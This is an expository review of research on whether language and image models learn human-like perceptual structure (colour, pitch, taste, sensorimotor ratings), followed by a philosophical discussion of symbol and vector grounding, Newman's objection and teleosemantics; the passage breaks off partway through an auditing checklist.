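*A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Olfactory Perception* (2023) trained a neural network to predict descriptions such as "fruity" from the atoms and bonds of about 5,000 molecules, and used the network's internal vectors as the map. On 400 new molecules, the network's predictions were closer to a trained panel's average ratings than the median panellist's ratings were. However, the map covers only single molecules, while most everyday smells are mixtures. It is also a learned embedding, so its individual coordinates aren't necessarily meaningful, even though the network predicts well.

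### What a learned embedding lacks by default

Compared with people's spaces for colour and pitch, a learned embedding has:

- no controlled stimulus. The pixels of a web photo depend on the object, the lamp, the camera and any editing, and nobody recorded the original spectrum. Researchers can render controlled images for a test, but this doesn't change what the model learned from.
- no unit. Cosines have no common scale across models, and they don't correspond to measured physical changes.
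- no threshold. A network usually gives a slightly different vector for any change in its input, however small. To find out which differences matter, researchers have to choose a task and measure how large a change the model needs to tell two stimuli apart.

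## How much perceptual structure do models learn from text, and what do images add?

Language models can learn from text roughly how colours, pitches and tastes relate to one another, but they match people less well on the finer structure of colour and on ratings of smell, touch and movement. Training on images probably helps with visual properties, but how much is unclear because the models compared also differ in other ways, such as their training text. The results also depend on the prompt, since a colour code such as #FF0000 specifies amounts of red, green and blue, while the word "red" does not.

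### Asking models to compare colours and sounds

Abdou and colleagues (2021) showed that language models' representations of colours partly match CIELAB, according to Singh and Chopra's *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026).

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked the models for their judgements directly. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written descriptions of two stimuli and requested a similarity rating. Each prompt included three example pairs with the ratings people had given them. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair and correlated the averages with human data:

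| Domain | Stimuli | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The score for consonants is better than it looks, because people's ratings had a reliability of only 0.46, compared with 0.90 for pitch. Four of the six sets of human data were already published, so they could have been in the models' training data, but the pitch and consonant data were new.

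The models rated tones an octave apart as especially similar, and a map of GPT-3's pitch ratings formed a helix with one turn per octave. A model could produce this result from books on music theory without learning anything about how notes sound, and GPT-4 explained its ratings in terms of octaves and frequency ratios.

Marjieh and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name 330 colours from a list of 15 names. They measured agreement with people on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance-level agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.59 in English, while people in an earlier laboratory study scored 0.73–0.75. GPT-4 overused "turquoise": it was the most common answer for 46 colours, compared with 15 for people. In Russian, GPT-4 separated dark blue from light blue, as Russian speakers do. The colour codes were the same in both languages, so the difference must have come from the language of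 the prompt.

### What a hex code contains

Marjieh and colleagues described each colour with a hex code, a notation that web designers use. The code has three pairs of digits, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light that a screen should produce, each from 0 (written 00) to 255 (written FF). The codes for six pure hues already form a rough colour wheel:

| Hue | Hex code | Amounts of red, green and blue | Distance from red |
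|---|---|---|---|
| Red | #FF0000 | (255, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Yellow | #FFFF00 | (255, 255, 0) | 255 |
| Green | #00FF00 | (0, 255, 0) | 361 |
| Cyan | #00FFFF | (0, 255, 255) | 442 |
| Blue | #0000FF | (0, 0, 255) | 361 |
| Magenta | #FF00FF | (255, 0, 255) | 255 |

The distance rises and then falls as we go round the hues, whichever hue we start from. A program could therefore draw the colour wheel by subtracting these numbers, without any information about how colours look or how people talk about them.

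Frequencies in hertz have a similar problem, because sorting 261.63, 293.66 and 329.63 Hz by size gives the correct order of pitch. Octaves are harder, because a model needs to use ratios or know some music theory to place 261.63 and 523.25 Hz close together.

The models may not do any subtraction, since they could translate a hex code into a colour name and then use what they have learned about the name. Many web pages list hex codes next to colour names, and when Singh and Chopra gave models a prompt containing #9B081A, the completions included "dark red" and "maroon". Even so, a colour wheel made from hex codes is weaker evidence that ordinary language contains the structure of colour than a colour wheel made from names.

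### Two studies of colour inside language models

In 2026, two groups examined the vectors inside open language models and reached seemingly conflicting conclusions. Singh and Chopra found maps of colour, pitch, taste and emotion that resemble people's, while Loyola and colleagues reported only weak agreement between language models and CIELAB.

| | Singh and Chopra | Loyola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
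| Colours | Hex codes in a fixed sentence | Names that people gave, such as "dull teal" |
| Vector used | Last token | Average over all tokens |
| Compared with | Human similarity judgements | CIELAB |
| Main measures | RSA and a rotation fit | CKA |
| Result for colour | A circle that is clearest in early-middle layers | Scores of 0.0–0.2, highest in early layers |

Singh and Chopra tested four models with three to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. A typical prompt was "The description of the color given as #9B081A". Other prompts gave pitches in hertz, and tastes and emotions as words. For each layer, they measured the distances between the prompts' vectors and made a map from them. They took the human data for colour, pitch and taste from the collection of Marjieh and colleagues, and for emotion from ratings of words.

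The colour maps were fragmented in the first layers, formed a circle in the early-middle layers and then lost that shape. In Qwen3 4B, agreement with people recovered briefly in later layers before falling again. Pitches formed a smooth arc in the middle layers. Emotions kept their arrangement deeper into the network than colours did.

For taste, the rotation fit gave high scores but RSA gave lower ones. The rotation fit gives inflated scores when there are few items. Two random flat maps of ten tastes, equal in size, would score about 0.4 on average, because the best rotation always produces some overlap.

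Loyola and colleagues tested five text models with two to nine billion parameters and one vision-language model. Their two main collections contain about 8,500 plain colour descriptions in ten languages and 21,000 creative ones, such as "garden's darkest night", in six languages. On both collections, the models' agreement with CIELAB peaked within the first six layers and fell by about 80% by the last layer.

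They also compared how each model arranges the same colours in different languages. The scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.7 and were highest at the input. They conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly shared across languages but only weakly related to perception.

### Do the prompts explain the difference?

The prompts probably explain part of the difference, but other differences between the studies make their scores hard to compare. In both, agreement declines in later layers, so the results differ mainly in how strong agreement is at its peak and whether it rises before declining.

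Singh and Chopra use the vector of each prompt's last token, which makes an early rise almost inevitable. Every pitch prompt ends in "Hz", so at layer 0, before the network has done any processing, the vectors are identical for all tones and can't form a map of pitch. Similarly, the last token of a colour prompt contains at most part of the hex code, so later layers have to bring in the rest.

Averaging the tokens avoids this problem, because "dark" and "green" both contribute from the start. When Loyola and colleagues used samples of 122 English descriptions, agreement peaked at layer 0 in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Layer 0 is only a lookup table of token vectors, so this much colour structure was already in the vectors for individual words.

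A low CKA score is also compatible with a clear colour wheel. Suppose a model's vectors vary equally along 50 independent directions, two of which match CIELAB's a* and b* axes perfectly, while the other 48 have nothing to do with colour. If CIELAB's three coordinates also vary equally, linear CKA is

2 / √(50 × 3) ≈ 0.16

This is within the range that Loyola and colleagues found, yet a plot of the two colour directions would show a perfect wheel. Real colour names differ in many ways besides colour. "Shark skin", for example, evokes fish and texture. In Singh and Chopra's prompts, only the code changes, so colour can account for more of the variation.

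Agreement with CIELAB depends heavily on how the colours are named. Loyola and colleagues separated English descriptions that contain a basic colour term, such as "bright red", from those that don't, such as "dull teal". Peak agreement was 0.31–0.41 for the first group and 0.07–0.10 for the second, so unusual names account for much of the weak agreement.

Other results suggest that a human-like map doesn't require hex codes. Modell and colleagues found a bent loop of hues using ordinary colour names, and Singh and Chopra derived their maps of taste and emotion from words. The choice of token doesn't fully explain the difference either. When Loyola and colleagues switched from the average to the last token, peak agreement fell from 0.22 to 0.04 in Mistral 7B but rose from 0.21 to 0.24 in Llama 3.1 8B.

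A direct test would give the same models the same colours as hex codes and as names, and score both with the same measure. Replacing each hex code with an arbitrary label would show how much the models get from the digits.

Part of the gap between 0.7 and 0.2 could come from the measure, because chance CKA is higher between two high-dimensional spaces than between a high-dimensional space and CIELAB, which has only three coordinates. With 200 colours and 50 effective dimensions in the model, the formula for linear CKA gives a chance level of about 0.20 between two languages and 0.05 between one language and CIELAB. Loyola and colleagues used a different version of CKA, so these figures are only a guide.

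The study's highest accuracy for colour classification was 96.7%, compared with 50% by chance, and came from a linear probe on Mistral 7B that sorted colours into warm and cool. A probe can do this by detecting words such as "red" and "green", even if the model's distances between colours differ greatly from people's.

Loyola and colleagues argue that layers with better colour geometry also support better classification. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between CKA and accuracy across layers was 0.70 on one dataset, but only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they calculated were statistically significant. Mistral 7B's probe performed best at layer 6, while in their separate tests on English descriptions, the model's agreement with CIELAB peaked at layer 0.

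### How word statistics could produce a colour wheel

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how a language model could arrange words in a circle without any perception. The explanation relies on translation symmetry, which for months means that the chance of two appearing near each other in text, adjusted for how common each word is, depends only on the time between them. January would then appear with February as often as June does with July. The researchers found that this symmetry describes real text well, and they prove that it makes simple word embeddings of a cyclic concept form a loop.

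They name the colour wheel as another cyclic concept, though their tests cover months, years and places. To see how the mechanism could work for hue, suppose that red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple are evenly spaced around a circle. For two words a and b, define

M(a, b) = [P(a, b) − P(a)P(b)] / ½[P(a, b) + P(a)P(b)]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they appear near each other. M is 0 if this happens as often as chance predicts, and close to the pointwise mutual information when the difference from chance is small. These co-occurrence rates are invented:

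| Steps apart on the circle | Co-occurrence relative to chance | M | M from the circle below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same word) | 3.00 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.86 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

A word embedding model learns vectors whose dot products approximate M. With three coordinates, the best it can do in this example is to give each word the vector

(0.67, 0.66 cos θ, 0.66 sin θ)

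where θ is 0 degrees for red, 60 for orange, 120 for yellow and so on. The first coordinate is the same for every word, so it disappears when we subtract the average vector. The other two put the words on a circle.

The circle reproduces M only approximately. Adding coordinates that go through two or three cycles for each trip around the hues can reduce the errors. These extra coordinates also bend the loop, which may be why the loop of colour names that Modell and colleagues found was not flat.

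The pattern doesn't depend entirely on sentences that mention two of the words together. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, embeddings with a moderate number of coordinates still preserved the months' arrangement. They attribute this to the many other words whose use changes with the seasons. Similarly, "sunset" and "fire" might connect red with orange even if nobody wrote the two colour words together.

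Colour words may follow the symmetry less closely than months do, because flags make the phrase "red, white and blue" common and some hues have more names than others. If the mechanism does apply to colours, it would fit the early peaks that Loyola and colleagues found, because token vectors could store these simple word statistics. A circle of colours would then not be distinctive evidence of perceptual knowledge, since months form a circle for the same reason.

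### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

Colour and pitch are unusual because people have written a lot about how their values relate. To test a much wider range of words, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used about 4,442 words that people had already rated on 18 scales:

- seven non-sensorimotor scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is
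- six sensory scales, which ask how much people experience something by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body
- five motor scales, which ask how much they experience it through actions of the head, mouth, arms, legs or torso

The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They collected the OpenAI models' ratings in May and June 2023, and none of the four models represents current systems. The models produced objections that they had no body, so the researchers worded the prompts to ask how much "human beings" experience each thing. The ratings therefore measure what the models have learned about people's experience.

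To set a benchmark, Xu and colleagues correlated the ratings of individual people with one another. They then checked whether each model's correlations with individuals were lower:

| Type of scale | Model-scale comparisons | No evidence that the model fell below people |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

All six of the sensory and motor successes belong to GPT-4. Its largest shortfall on a sensory scale was for hearing.

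Noise in individual ratings makes this benchmark easier to reach, so failing it is more informative than passing it. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.25, and everyone's ratings are equally noisy versions of the same underlying scale, then each person's ratings correlate at 0.5 with that scale. A model that also correlates at 0.5 with the scale would correlate at 0.25 with individuals and meet the benchmark, even though it captured only a quarter of the scale's variance.

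Differences in sample size are unlikely to explain the decline across the table. The benchmark used 22,730 pairs of people for each non-sensorimotor scale, 105 for each sensory scale and 196 for each motor scale. Smaller samples make shortfalls harder to detect, yet the sensory and motor scales had more shortfalls.

The decline differs between companies. Xu and colleagues also used RSA to compare how people and models arranged the words when all the scales of one type were combined. For the OpenAI models, agreement was only slightly lower on sensory scales than on non-sensorimotor ones, but much lower on motor scales. For the Google models, agreement was about equally weak on sensory and motor scales. Motor ratings may be poor because people seldom describe which muscles or limbs they use; a text about kicking a ball, for example, is unlikely to mention the torso.

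### Human-like concepts from text

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* reaches a more favourable conclusion about learning from text. It mainly studies Llama 3 70B, which was trained only to predict text. The researchers gave the model descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and took the vector from which it would predict the matching word, in this case "moon". After seeing 24 examples of the task, the model produced the exact word for 89% of descriptions.

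They then used these vectors to predict how people rate items within a category, such as the speed or size of animals. The correlation with human ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and property, with a median of 0.82. Text often states or implies that cheetahs are fast and elephants are large, so a model can learn many such orderings without seeing an animal.

The two studies' data conflict less than their conclusions do. Attempts to reconstruct the dimensions behind people's similarity judgements from Llama's vectors left the largest gaps in colour, followed by texture and shape. Dimensions from human judgements also explained more activity in early visual areas of the brain than Llama's vectors did. Text seems to teach a model many facts about objects but leave out some of the visual detail that people use to compare them.

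A model can learn these facts without using them as people do. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 293 abstract nouns. The models listed four properties or associations for each noun, as people had done in an earlier experiment. Another model sorted the answers into sensorimotor, emotional, social and verbal associations. For "justice", a person might mention anger or a courtroom, while a model might mention fairness or law.

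For each category, the researchers calculated the share of answers that fell into it for each noun, then correlated people's shares with each model's. The best model's correlation averaged 0.37 over the four categories, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the highest score was 0.33. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotional ones than people did. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

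The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, touch, sound and emotion. The best average correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. A low score on free responses doesn't show that a model lacks the information, because those responses also depend on what comes up first. A model that rates nouns well may still not use the information unless it is asked to.

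Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for this information inside two Gemma 3 models. For most scales, the best-matching feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6–0.8. They found matching features even for the sensory scales, on which the models' own ratings were far below the human level. Picking the best of many features inflates these correlations a little, but with 751 nouns a chance correlation is typically only about ±0.04. A more serious concern is that a feature could respond to concrete words in general and so correlate with several sensory scales. Chlapanis and colleagues caution that the features capture broad patterns of meaning and are not specific to one scale.

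### What training on images adds

The best way to measure the effect of images would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without. Researchers can't do this with commercial models. For example, GPT-4 had visual training and GPT-3.5 did not, but GPT-4 was also a stronger language model.

Xu and colleagues tried to work around this by checking which ratings improved. If images helped, GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 should be greatest on scales closely related to vision. They measured this relation by correlating people's ratings on each scale with their ratings of how much they experience something by sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy something is to imagine, but only 0.01 for taste. Across the 18 scales, the relation to vision explained about 70% of the variance in GPT-4's advantage and 26% of the variance in Gemini's advantage over PaLM.

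Training on images could explain this pattern, but so could other differences between the models. Better text training might help most with concrete words, which are also the words people associate with sight. Some scales also had little room for improvement. GPT-3.5's pleasantness ratings already had a correlation of 0.90 with people's, and GPT-4's had one of 0.93.

Other results in the same paper weaken the case for images. In the comparison with individual people, GPT-3.5 fell far short on taste and GPT-4 almost closed the gap, although taste is almost unrelated to vision in the human ratings. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Visual training therefore isn't necessary to reach GPT-4's level of performance, even if it contributed to GPT-4's results.

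Marjieh and colleagues found no special benefit for colour. GPT-4's correlation with people was higher than the average of the two earlier models by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch and taste, and 0.14 for consonants. They attribute the improvement to richer training on text. However, hex codes may hide some of the benefit of images because they give every model a usable description of the colour.

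*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared four OpenAI models and found that the larger ones gave ratings closer to people's. But GPT-4 did better overall than GPT-4o, so newer multimodal models aren't always better. All four models' ratings were further from people's than human raters' were from one another.

Images may help mainly with words for things that people can see. Pezzelle and colleagues (2021), cited by Chlapanis and colleagues, found that visual training brought representations of concrete word pairs closer to human judgements but did little for abstract ones. In their colour study, Loyola and colleagues found that agreement between languages fell from 0.56 at the input of PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model, to 0.34 at its last layer. The fall was similar in the text-only Gemma 2 2B, from 0.60 to 0.30. They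 leave open whether visual training makes the last layers agree better with CIELAB.

An image encoder receives colour much more directly, as pixel values, the same three numbers that a hex code contains. How much colour information the embedding retains depends on training. Some methods randomly alter an image's colours and train the encoder to give both versions similar vectors, which encourages it to ignore colour. Training on captions encourages it to retain colour only when the captions mention it or when it helps to identify something.

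A model can also encode colour information without relying on it. Researchers have used linear probes to read colour from CLIP, SigLIP and DINO encoders, but the dimensions that Du and colleagues derived from Gemini Pro Vision's choices included none for particular colours. To measure colour geometry in a joint space, researchers could embed plain colour patches and the names of the same colours, then compare the distances within each set with those in CIELAB.

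Visually grounded speech models, which are trained on photos paired with spoken descriptions instead of written text, offer another way to separate the effects of language and images. These models can still learn which words occur together in the descriptions, so if one arranges colour words in a wheel, that structure need not come from the photos. Researchers could isolate the effect of colour by training one model on colour photos and another on black-and-white versions, with the same recordings. Any consistent difference in how the two models arrange colour words would come from the colours in the photos.

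### Comparison with people blind from birth

People who have been blind from birth also learn about colour without seeing it. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which blind people's understanding of colour concepts resembled that of sighted people. But *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* cites research in which blind people learned about appearance mainly by inference and differed markedly from sighted people in what they knew about colour.

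These findings can both be true if they concern different kinds of knowledge. Someone can learn from conversation that orange lies between red and yellow, but it is harder to learn the colour of every animal this way, because speakers rarely mention what listeners can already see. Similarly, language models can arrange basic colours in a circle, but they match people's judgements about objects less well when those judgements depend on colour or texture.

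The comparison has limits, because blind people learn from much more than text. They learn about shape, size and texture by touch, and they can ask questions and handle the objects they are talking about. They also need far less language. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. Blind people's knowledge of colour therefore shows that sight isn't necessary for learning how colours relate, but it doesn't show that a model could learn everything blind people know from text alone.

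## What would it take for an embedding space to be grounded?

For an embedding space to be grounded in the sense that matters for reference, its vectors must be about things in the world, not just about other representations. On one prominent account, this requires that the vectors carry information about those things and that training kept the vectors because that information was useful. Having the same layout as the world is not enough to meet these two conditions. Input from a camera can help the vectors carry information about the world, but it does not help meet the second condition.

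### Several senses of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, separate five senses of "grounding" that researchers often mix:

| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and representations of perception or movement | "Football" and the movement of kicking |
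| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of an expression | Asking "which Paris?" to clear up a misunderstanding |
| Epistemic | An expression and a store of facts | A medical program looking up a symptom |

They argue that only referential grounding connects representations to the world. Linking "football" to a stored image of a pitch doesn't explain how the image comes to be about a pitch. The same applies to CLIP's link between captions and photos, since both are representations. Two speakers who agree on how to use "Paris" must already be able to refer to the city. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant sense but argues that nobody has yet shown how models could achieve it.

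### The dictionary and the octopus

Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990 with the example of someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. Harnad thought AI programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules had the same problem, so their symbols had meaning only for the people who interpreted them.

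His solution was to connect symbols to two kinds of sensory representation. Iconic representations preserve the shapes that objects project onto the senses, and categorical ones pick out features that members of a category share. He expected neural networks to provide both. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this is only sensorimotor grounding, and that the sensory representations need grounding too. They call the neural network version of the problem the Vector Grounding Problem. A language model's vectors summarise how tokens occur together, so they seem to relate tokens only to other tokens, as the dictionary relates symbols only to other symbols.

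Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from form alone. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) summarises their definitions. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks or bytes. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate, so text provides only one side of it.

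In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two castaways on separate islands exchange telegraph messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus, which has never encountered a coconut, would fail if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. But even if the octopus never made a mistake, that would not settle whether its messages were about coconuts.

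### Can language provide its own grounding?

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that meaning can lie in conceptual role, or how a concept relates to other concepts. This is plausible for a word like "larger", but less so for "coconut". Someone who can infer that A is larger than C from the facts that A is larger than B and B is larger than C has learned much of what "larger" means. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally coherent, so something else must connect one of them to our world.

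*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) rejects the demand for referential grounding as a "redundant and unfeasible myth". It draws on William Rapaport's point that people also connect their internal representation of a word to their internal representation of what they perceive. Perception would then add more representations without giving access to anything outside them. People therefore can't step outside their own minds to compare a representation with an object, but the object may still have helped cause the representation.

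Another reply is that text already has connections to the world. Rhee reports that Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in training data have histories of referring to things, and that Koch argues that a model can inherit reference through these histories. People who never met Napoleon refer to him in this way. Rhee accepts this but thinks it doesn't explain how a model tells Paris in France from Paris in Texas. He argues that reference depends on a whole profile of uses, distinctions and corrections, which training turns into numerical relations. He concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference that comes from people's dealings with the world.

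These are histories of how people have used words. If a researcher finds a direction in CLIP and labels it "brightness", the label refers to brightness because of how people use that word, which doesn't show that the direction refers to brightness too.

### Newman's objection

Many of the comparisons in earlier sections ask whether a space has the same structure as something else. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman showed how little such a match can establish. His target was Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the external world. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, sets out the proof, which works for an embedding space as follows:

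1. Take the vectors for red, orange and green, and suppose that only red and orange are close to each other.
2. Choose any three other things, such as a teapot, a bicycle and a shoe.
3. Pair red with the teapot, orange with the bicycle and green with the shoe.
4. Define a relation R that holds between two of the objects exactly when their partners are close. R then holds between the teapot and the bicycle, and between no other pair.
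5. The objects under R now have exactly the same structure as the vectors under closeness.

The same method works for exact distances, because we can define the "distance" between the teapot and the bicycle as the distance between red and orange. A space with n vectors therefore matches some set of relations among any n things. If we claim only that the world contains relations with the same structure as the space, we are claiming no more than that it contains at least n things.

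R is just a list of pairs, so Newman considered excluding such "fictitious" relations and allowing only real ones, or only important ones. But someone who knows only the structure can't tell which relations are real or important.

Specifying the objects doesn't solve the problem either. Newman imagined a map with a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two who know each other, so that the map has the same structure as the group. Knowing that the objects are people rules out the dots. But Votsis points out that we could also paint lines between the actual people who know each other. "Knows" and "has a painted line to" would then be different relations with the same structure among the same people.

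Newman concluded that a claim about structure is informative only if it specifies which relation has that structure, and this requires knowing more than the structure. Russell conceded the point in a letter to him.

### Natural and causal relations

One reply to Newman is to allow only natural relations, such as those that appear in scientific laws. This would rule out R but keep similarity in reflected light. The claim could then be false. For example, if we compare the distances between ten colour vectors with the CIELAB distances between ten colours, most of the 3.6 million ways of pairing vectors with colours will fit badly.

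Studies that compare models with CIELAB therefore escape Newman's objection, but only because the researchers specify both the relation and the pairs. They know which vector belongs to which colour because they gave the model the colour's name or code, so this link does not come from the model's distances. A good match shows that the model arranges the colours correctly.

Different natural relations can also have the same structure. Ten vectors along a line might match ten brightnesses, ten weights or ten loudness levels equally well. Even when we know the relation, symmetry can leave it unclear which vector matches which item, as with the corners of a square.

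A causal restriction is stronger because it allows only relations among the things that produced the representations. If changes in light caused the differences between the ten vectors, the restriction rules out weight and loudness. Russell similarly assumed that relations among perceptions mirror relations among the events that cause them.

Votsis uses Russell's assumption to defend the view that structural knowledge is informative. We know from arithmetic that 133 + 123 = 256, but we can still learn something about two piles of objects by counting them. Similarly, finding a structure by observation can be informative even if we could have derived the same structure mathematically in advance. He doesn't claim that structure picks out a unique physical relation, and he calls the idea that we could ever pick one out a myth.

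*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations between objects but not which objects they are. The second kind of knowledge is far from trivial and may be enough to translate one embedding space into another, but reference requires knowing which objects they are.

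### What convergence leaves undecided

Newman's triviality objection does not apply to agreement between two models, because researchers specify the relation (distance between vectors) and know which items to pair. It does apply to the claim that both models match reality, if no one specifies which relation in reality they match. Huh and colleagues specify one in their idealised argument, namely how often events occur together. This avoids the objection, but the models then match the frequencies of events, and different events can have the same frequencies.

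*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers a different argument that representations correspond to the world, adapted from the "no miracles" argument for scientific theories. If a network's internal states didn't at least roughly correspond to things in the world, its accurate predictions on new data would be a miracle. Successful prediction is good evidence that the states correspond to something, but it doesn't show what. A "dog" detector that responds to grass will still succeed on new photos if all the dogs are on grass.

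*The Concept of Representation in ML* connects this to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. A dog produces a pattern of light, then an image on the retina, then activity in the brain. In poor light, a horse might produce the same activity. Correlation can't determine whether the activity represents dogs, a pattern of light, or "a dog, or a horse in poor light". Even if two models' representations matched perfectly, both could have this ambiguity.

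The paper also treats the inflated similarity scores that Gröger and colleagues found in large models as a practical example of the disjunction problem. But that inflation came from chance, and calibrating the scores against shuffled captions can correct it. Calibration won't remove the correlation between dogs and the light they reflect, because the two really do occur together.

### Information and function

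A common response to the disjunction problem is to appeal to function. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke in an empty forest doesn't represent anything. According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents something if it has the function of carrying information about it, and it gets this function from evolution or learning. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and natural selection kept them because they do. If one fires when there is no edge, that is an error. Without the function, it wouldn't be an error, because whatever made the neuron fire would just be one more thing it responds to.

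Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the theory to language models. People who interact with the world write the training text, so the text carries indirect information about the world. Developers then fine-tune chat models to give accurate answers. If an internal state persists through this training because it helps the model give true answers, it has the function of carrying information about whatever makes those answers true.

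In a 2026 blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text could be enough for grounding in restricted domains. For example, a model that predicts legal moves in a board game does better if its internal state tracks the board.

The argument from fine-tuning depends on what the training rewards. If human raters reward answers that sound right, a state may survive because it makes answers convincing. Its function would then concern the raters' reactions, even if most of the convincing answers were true.

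A reader of the post raised a different objection. Engineers also tune simple controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour, so by the same reasoning a thermostat might represent temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they claim only that some internal states have content, not that the system understands anything. They also allow that a model's content may not match any human concept. In that case, the label "brightness" would be at best an approximation.

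### Does a camera supply the anchor?

A camera provides a causal connection to light, but most image models don't receive calibrated measurements of it. For each point in a simplified photo,

v = lamp strength × reflectance × exposure

where reflectance is the share of light that the surface reflects. Most image files then store v on a curve. In the common sRGB standard, except for very dark values, the stored number is

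255 × (1.055 v^(1/2.4) − 0.055)

A grey card can therefore have different pixel values in two photos, and two different cards can have the same one:

| Lamp | Reflectance | Exposure | v | Pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | 118 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.36 | 162 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.18 | 118 |

White balance changes colour in a similar way. Suppose white paper under a warm lamp gives red, green and blue values of (1.0, 0.8, 0.5). The camera may multiply them by 0.8, 1 and 1.6, which makes the paper neutral at (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). If orange paper in white light gives the same values and the camera applies the same correction, the orange paper will look neutral too.

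This doesn't rule out reference, because context also changes how light a surface looks to people. The camera's processing preserves some relations, too. If one card reflects twice as much light as another under the same lamp, its v is twice as high at any exposure, unless the camera records the brighter card as pure white. A network could therefore learn the relative lightness of surfaces without learning how much light there was.

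Fixed camera settings and a reference card in every photo would turn pixel values into measurements with a physical unit. But this would improve only the information, and the second condition concerns how the model learns from it. To illustrate the difference, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and does over a lifetime. A model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have extremely rich links between words, images and movements, but it would only be predicting recordings. They conclude that a model that receives pixels needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels.

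### Testing a direction labelled "brightness"

Suppose a direction in an image encoder appears to track how light a surface is. It might instead track pixel values, since the two usually rise together. To separate them, a researcher could photograph a card against a fixed background and change one or two things at a time:

| Change | If the direction tracks the card's pixel values | If it tracks the card's lightness |
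|---|---|---|
| Double the exposure | Score rises | No change |
| Use a card with twice the reflectance | Score rises | Score rises |
| Use that card and halve the lamp's strength | No change | Score rises |

The third test is the most informative. The card's pixels stay the same while the background gets darker, so the encoder can detect the lighter card only by comparing it with its surroundings.

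The encoder should also respond similarly to the same change in reflectance when the lamp, camera or background is different. Researchers could give the direction a threshold in physical units by finding the smallest change that the encoder can detect reliably.

A lawful response doesn't show that the model uses the direction. To test this, the researcher could shift the vector along the direction and check whether "a white card in shadow" moves above "a grey card in sunlight" in a caption search. To investigate the direction's function, they could retrain the encoder on captions with all references to lightness removed. If the direction disappeared, this would suggest that the original training kept it because lightness helped to match photos with captions.

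### Auditing a grounding claim

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, first posted in 2025, turn questions like these into a general checklist. The auditor first states what each symbol should mean and how to measure errors, then assesses:

- **Origin:** whether the parts that link symbols to meanings belong to the system, and whether it learned them
- **Accuracy:** whether single symbols and combinations have the intended meanings
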